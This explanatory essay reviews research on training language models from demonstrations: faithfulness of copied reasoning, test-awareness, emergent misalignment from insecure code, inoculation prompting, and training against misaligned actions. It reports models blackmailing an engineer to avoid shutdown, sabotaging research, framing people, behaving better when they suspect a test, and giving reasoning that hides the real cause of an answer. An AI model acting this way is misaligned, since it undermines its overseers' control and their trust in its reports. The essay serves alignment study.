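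This failure makes the number of attempts needed grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Suppose a problem has 20 decisions with two options each, the model chooses at random, and a wrong choice soon leads to a dead end. If the model goes back to the latest decision and takes the other option, it will make about 10 wrong turns before reaching the goal. If it can only start over, it will need about a million attempts on average. According to the paper, RL teaches the model where the difficult decisions are, so that it spends its effort there.

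The limitation comes from the demonstrations, not the loss. The same paper proves that SFT on the RL-trained model's reasoning, including its wrong turns, also teaches a base model to backtrack efficiently. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' experiments, in which reasoning about the game Countdown improved a student model's mathematics but polished human solutions did not. It also suggests why developers prefer to copy reasoning models rather than human experts, who could write down their dead ends but seldom do.

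### Whether copied reasoning is faithful

There is little reason to expect copied reasoning to reflect what produced the student's answer. When a teacher writes "I rejected option B because the units don't match", the sentence may accurately describe the teacher's calculation. A student that learns to write such sentences may reject option B for another reason, and the loss doesn't measure whether the stated reason is the real one.

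Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to train for faithfulness directly. Like Lobo and colleagues, they cut a model's reasoning short to see how much its answer depended on the missing steps, but tracked the answer's probability after each step. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the examples that scored best.

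The gains were small and did not carry over between datasets. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, GPT-3.5's faithfulness rose from 0.40 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of that rise did not come from selecting faithful examples, since training on all of the model's reasoning gave 0.49. On algebra problems the score fell from 0.64 to 0.62, which is within the margin of error. Llama became more faithful on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but its accuracy there dropped by about 20 per cent.

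These models are old. A more general problem is that the examples were faithful to the model that wrote them, but fine-tuning changes the model, and it can learn to write similar text that no longer reflects its calculation. The measure also gives low scores to models that can answer well without written reasoning. Ley and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered TruthfulQA as well without reasoning as with it, so its reasoning counted as unfaithful by definition, even if it accurately described how the model reached its answers.

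Recent measurements on distilled models look more encouraging at first. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) compared the answer a model would give immediately with the answer it gave after reasoning. Distilled models changed their answer in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24 per cent for full reasoning models. The distilled models were less certain at the start, and reasoning often corrected their initial mistakes. Their reasoning therefore often affects the answer, and they depend on it more than full reasoning models, the kind they are distilled from, perhaps because copying the reasoning did little to improve their immediate answers.

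Influence on the answer is only part of faithfulness, though. In the maze experiment, writing a log greatly improved the path even when the log described a different maze, so those logs never explained the path.

Another test checks whether a model leaves out reasons for its answer. The researcher adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C, and checks whether a model that switches to C mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were much more faithful by this measure than models without reasoning training. That study used only hints about the user's opinion, on questions from one general-knowledge test. Other work reviewed in the paper found that reasoning is also often unfaithful in ordinary use, when no hint is planted. None of the three models was a distilled student, so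 the result doesn't show how much of a teacher's faithfulness a student keeps when it copies the teacher's reasoning. A student could learn to mention hints simply because the teacher's text mentions them.

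## How demonstrations leave the reason for a behaviour open

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open a locked car without the key, and the demonstrated reply is "Sorry, I can't help with that." The demonstrator may have refused because the user could be a thief, because the developer had banned questions about locks, or because the request looked like a test. A model that gives this reply a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 on it, whichever reason it has learned. The reasons lead to different behaviour on other prompts.

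| New prompt | Model that avoids harm | Model that avoids the topic of locks | Model that refuses when it suspects a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks how Victorian locks worked | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| A user casually asks how to read a partner's private messages | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| One step of a long, ordinary-looking job involves breaking into a car | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |

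More demonstrations can rule out some of these reasons. A few helpful answers about antique locks would be evidence against a ban on the topic. Suspicion of a test is harder to rule out, because developers write most refusal demonstrations for safety training, and the requests in them tend to look like tests.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found signs of this problem. In its report on tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says that the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked during evaluations that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved moderately more. Sonnet 4.5 had trained on honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave, so Anthropic left these out of Opus 4.5's training. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less often, but by the end of training it did so about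 as often as Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suspects that training Opus 4.5 to think about users' motives had taught it to consider testing as one of them. Suppressing the representations of being tested changed Opus 4.5's behaviour only slightly, so suspecting a test seems to affect it less than it affected Sonnet 4.5.

### Insecure code and an innocent reason

A model can also learn a bad reason for a behaviour from a narrow set of demonstrations. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

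*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from that work. One contained secure code for the same requests. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant without bad intentions could have written the code for the class, whereas secretly putting flaws into someone's program suggests malice.

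A model could fit the original data just as well by writing insecure code and behaving normally otherwise. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites research that offers a reason why it might become misaligned more generally instead. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad behaviour came to share an internal representation of general misalignment, and this broad solution had a lower loss and was more stable than a narrow one.

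Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs, and those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that the original misalignment rate of 20 per cent came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

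The models that did become misaligned had, on average, learned 93 per cent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment rose significantly. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that point after 8 of 40 training steps. Stopping training early may therefore let a model learn a narrow behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned, although a small change in its other answers could go undetected.

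The innocent reason also protected less than it first seemed to. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational version and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they worded the questions like the training prompts, mentioning class preparation and legitimate purposes, 7.1 per cent of answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, and GPT-4o trained on the educational version reached only 0.3 per cent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which training on the educational version raised misalignment significantly above its level before training.

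Adding good demonstrations can also hide the misalignment a model learns from bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent helpful replies. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 25 per cent when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. The training data were consistent with behaving badly only when a request looks like programming, and GPT-4o learned something close to that.

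### Describing the bad behaviour during training

If an innocent reason in the prompt limits how far bad behaviour spreads, developers could add one deliberately. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a system prompt to every training example and removed it after training. With the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code but showed almost no emergent misalignment.

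A prompt that described a model whose code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that did not mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues propose that if the system prompt already makes insecure code likely, training changes the weights less, so the answers to other prompts change less too. This explanation fits the gradient described earlier.

This method has the same weakness as the educational data. Models trained this way produced misaligned answers when Dubiński and colleagues gave them a harmless system prompt telling them to be direct and honest. The same prompt did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

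### Good conduct with more deliberation

Developers of safe models, by contrast, want good behaviour to spread beyond the demonstrations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to achieve this after Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it could blackmail him. The others give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

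The team first generated scenarios similar to the tests and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Averaged over the three tests, the model's rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The researchers then generated new replies with an extra system prompt that urged openness, honesty and respect for human decisions. They again kept only those in which the assistant behaved well, and removed the extra prompt before training. Training on these replies, which contained more reasoning about ethics, reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

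In the most efficient dataset, users asked for advice about their own dilemmas, and the model itself faced no temptations. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more often without human approval. Claude declines to name a limit, explains why people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests faster ways to get their approval.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
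|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice dialogues | 3 million | about 1% |

In the final step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view, the document that sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19 per cent, so dialogues about ethical dilemmas were not enough by themselves.

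These comparisons don't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The researchers generated new replies instead of removing the reasoning from existing ones, so the replies could also differ in tone or in the action chosen. The less effective replies also contained some ethical reasoning, such as one in which the assistant says that sabotage would compromise its integrity. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. But training on replies written with a hidden prompt also teaches a model to behave as if the prompt were there. In the most effective version, the prompt described an assistant deeply opposed to deception, and the model may have learned that attitude regardless of how much reasoning the replies contained.

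The model trained on advice also scored as the least misaligned overall on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment. Training on test-like scenarios did not improve results on such held-out measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments with Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

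Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a sabotage test when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude. Its earlier safety training may have partly taught it how a character called Claude behaves, rather than why sabotage is wrong.

To find out whether such gains last, Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a smaller Claude model through RL. Three had trained on documents about the constitution and then had different kinds of SFT, while the fourth had only ordinary SFT. The advantage of the constitution training persisted through RL. However, this RL rewarded harmless behaviour, which the constitution training also encouraged. None of the four versions was trained on the advice dialogues without the documents, and the experiment doesn't show what RL on mathematics or programming would do.

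### The same demonstrations after different documents

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether an explanation can determine what a model learns from demonstrations. They trained base models on generated documents discussing a model spec (a developer's description of how a model should behave), then fine-tuned the models on demonstrations that followed the spec.

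In one experiment, researchers used demonstrations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. They first trained one Llama 3.1 8B model on documents that attributed these preferences to valuing affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. They then trained both models on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first model favoured cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

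The documents described these values openly, so the models did not have to infer them from the cheese demonstrations. But models that had read the documents and received only general instruction training showed the values less strongly. The cheese demonstrations therefore strengthened the values, despite not covering fashion or politics.

The team then applied the method to a test in which a model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by causing harm. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The demonstrations were short conversations, quite unlike the test. The table gives the average percentage of misaligned actions.

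| Model | Before | SFT with written reasoning | Documents, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

Training on documents before SFT without written reasoning also worked better than SFT with written reasoning and no documents. But the documents totalled 41 million tokens, and the advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. Without the documents, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misaligned actions when trained on up to 80,000 demonstrations that included written reasoning.

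Li and colleagues also compared explanations with more detailed rules. They wrote three specs with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added many subrules to match the explained version's length. Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 per cent of cases with the plain rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations.

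### When the explanation fades

Documents about good behaviour do not always have this effect. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with a model similar to its reasoning model o4-mini. One version trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose the right action in fictional scenarios. These documents included why the systems rejected the alternative. A second version trained on documents about systems that chose the wrong action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RL on reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

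The version trained on documents about good behaviour did best on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On most of the chat tests, however, it scored about the same as the version trained on documents about bad behaviour, and both did at least as well as the version trained without the documents. Average scores on tests of autonomous work did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped mainly by making alignment more prominent to the model, whether they described good or bad behaviour.

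This contradicts Li and colleagues less than it appears to. They trained on documents and then on demonstrations of the values, and in their experiments neither alone came close to the effect of both. OpenAI's later training contained no such demonstrations, so the stories had to influence behaviour by themselves.

Further SFT can also reduce the improvement. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) continued training two of Li and colleagues' finished Qwen3-32B models on harmless instructions that the original model had answered. At its worst point, the model trained only on demonstrations had lost 88 per cent of its improvement on the email tests, while the model that had first been trained on the documents had lost 39 per cent. The researchers ran each test only once, but the difference is large.

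They also found that the alignment training could lower a model's score on science questions, an effect Li and colleagues had not measured. Qwen3-32B scored 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond before the training and 46 per cent after SFT on demonstrations written by Claude. Mixing about 3,000 of Qwen's own replies to ordinary instructions into a similar training set of about 10,000 demonstrations kept the score at 69 per cent, and the model took misaligned actions in only 4 per cent of cases. Adding the ordinary replies after the alignment training also restored the score, but undid most of the improvement in behaviour.

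### Whether a stated reason is only more text

One objection is that a stated reason is only more text to imitate. As with copied reasoning in mathematics, a model could learn to write "this might hurt someone" before refusing, without the risk of harm affecting its decision.

One of de la Fuente and Conmy's smaller experiments gives this objection some support. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 150 arithmetic and algebra problems whose solutions ended with the answer in a box. On questions about other subjects, the model then boxed its answer only 10.3 per cent of the time. Starting every training reply with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer raised this to 94.5 per cent. Whether the boxed answers themselves counted towards the loss made no real difference.

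But the sentence "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which does not mention boxes, produced more than half of the gain, raising the figure to 62.5 per cent. Other neutral sentences gave figures between 21.5 and 44.5 per cent. The researchers cannot explain the effect, but suggest that the most successful of these sentences may make the model treat any question as an exercise.

Even the remaining gain may arise simply because the model writes that it always boxes its answers and then continues consistently with that sentence. The sentence also states a policy without including any reason for it.

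In another experiment, the same researchers varied the reason for a recommended action but kept the action the same. In one example, a user asks whether to kill a harmless spider or move it outside. Both replies recommend moving it, one because the spider may be able to suffer and the other because moving it avoids a mess. Models trained on replies of the first kind later expressed more concern for animals. However, another model graded how much concern the replies showed, so a model that had only learned to mention suffering would also have scored well.

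The insecure-code experiments are harder to reconcile with the objection. The innocent reason for the code appeared in the user's message, which standard SFT leaves out of the loss, so the model did not learn to write it. Including the reason still changed what the model learned from the same code. Copying phrases also can't explain why training on advice about other people's dilemmas made Claude less likely to commit blackmail, because the blackmail test measures actions.

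Including a reason in a demonstrated refusal may help the model learn to refuse for that reason, because the reason is harder to predict than the refusal alone. "Sorry, I can't help with that" fits any forbidden request, but a reply that explains how a car's owner would suffer depends on who would be harmed and how. A model has to represent those facts to predict such replies well, and training may then connect them to the decision to refuse. The loss doesn't guarantee this connection, and if the refusal comes before the explanation, the text of the explanation can't influence it.

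A model's reasons can also be bad. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, models that learned long mathematical reasoning became more likely to reason their way into complying with harmful requests. Even a good reason does not show why the model gives it. After training on the constitution, Anthropic's experimental models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap, so learning to describe Claude's values was not quite the same as adopting them.

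Measuring a model's actions does not fully reveal why it behaves well either, because it may do so only when it suspects a test. Anthropic stopped using its tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing as its main evidence about this kind of misbehaviour because they so often made Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested.
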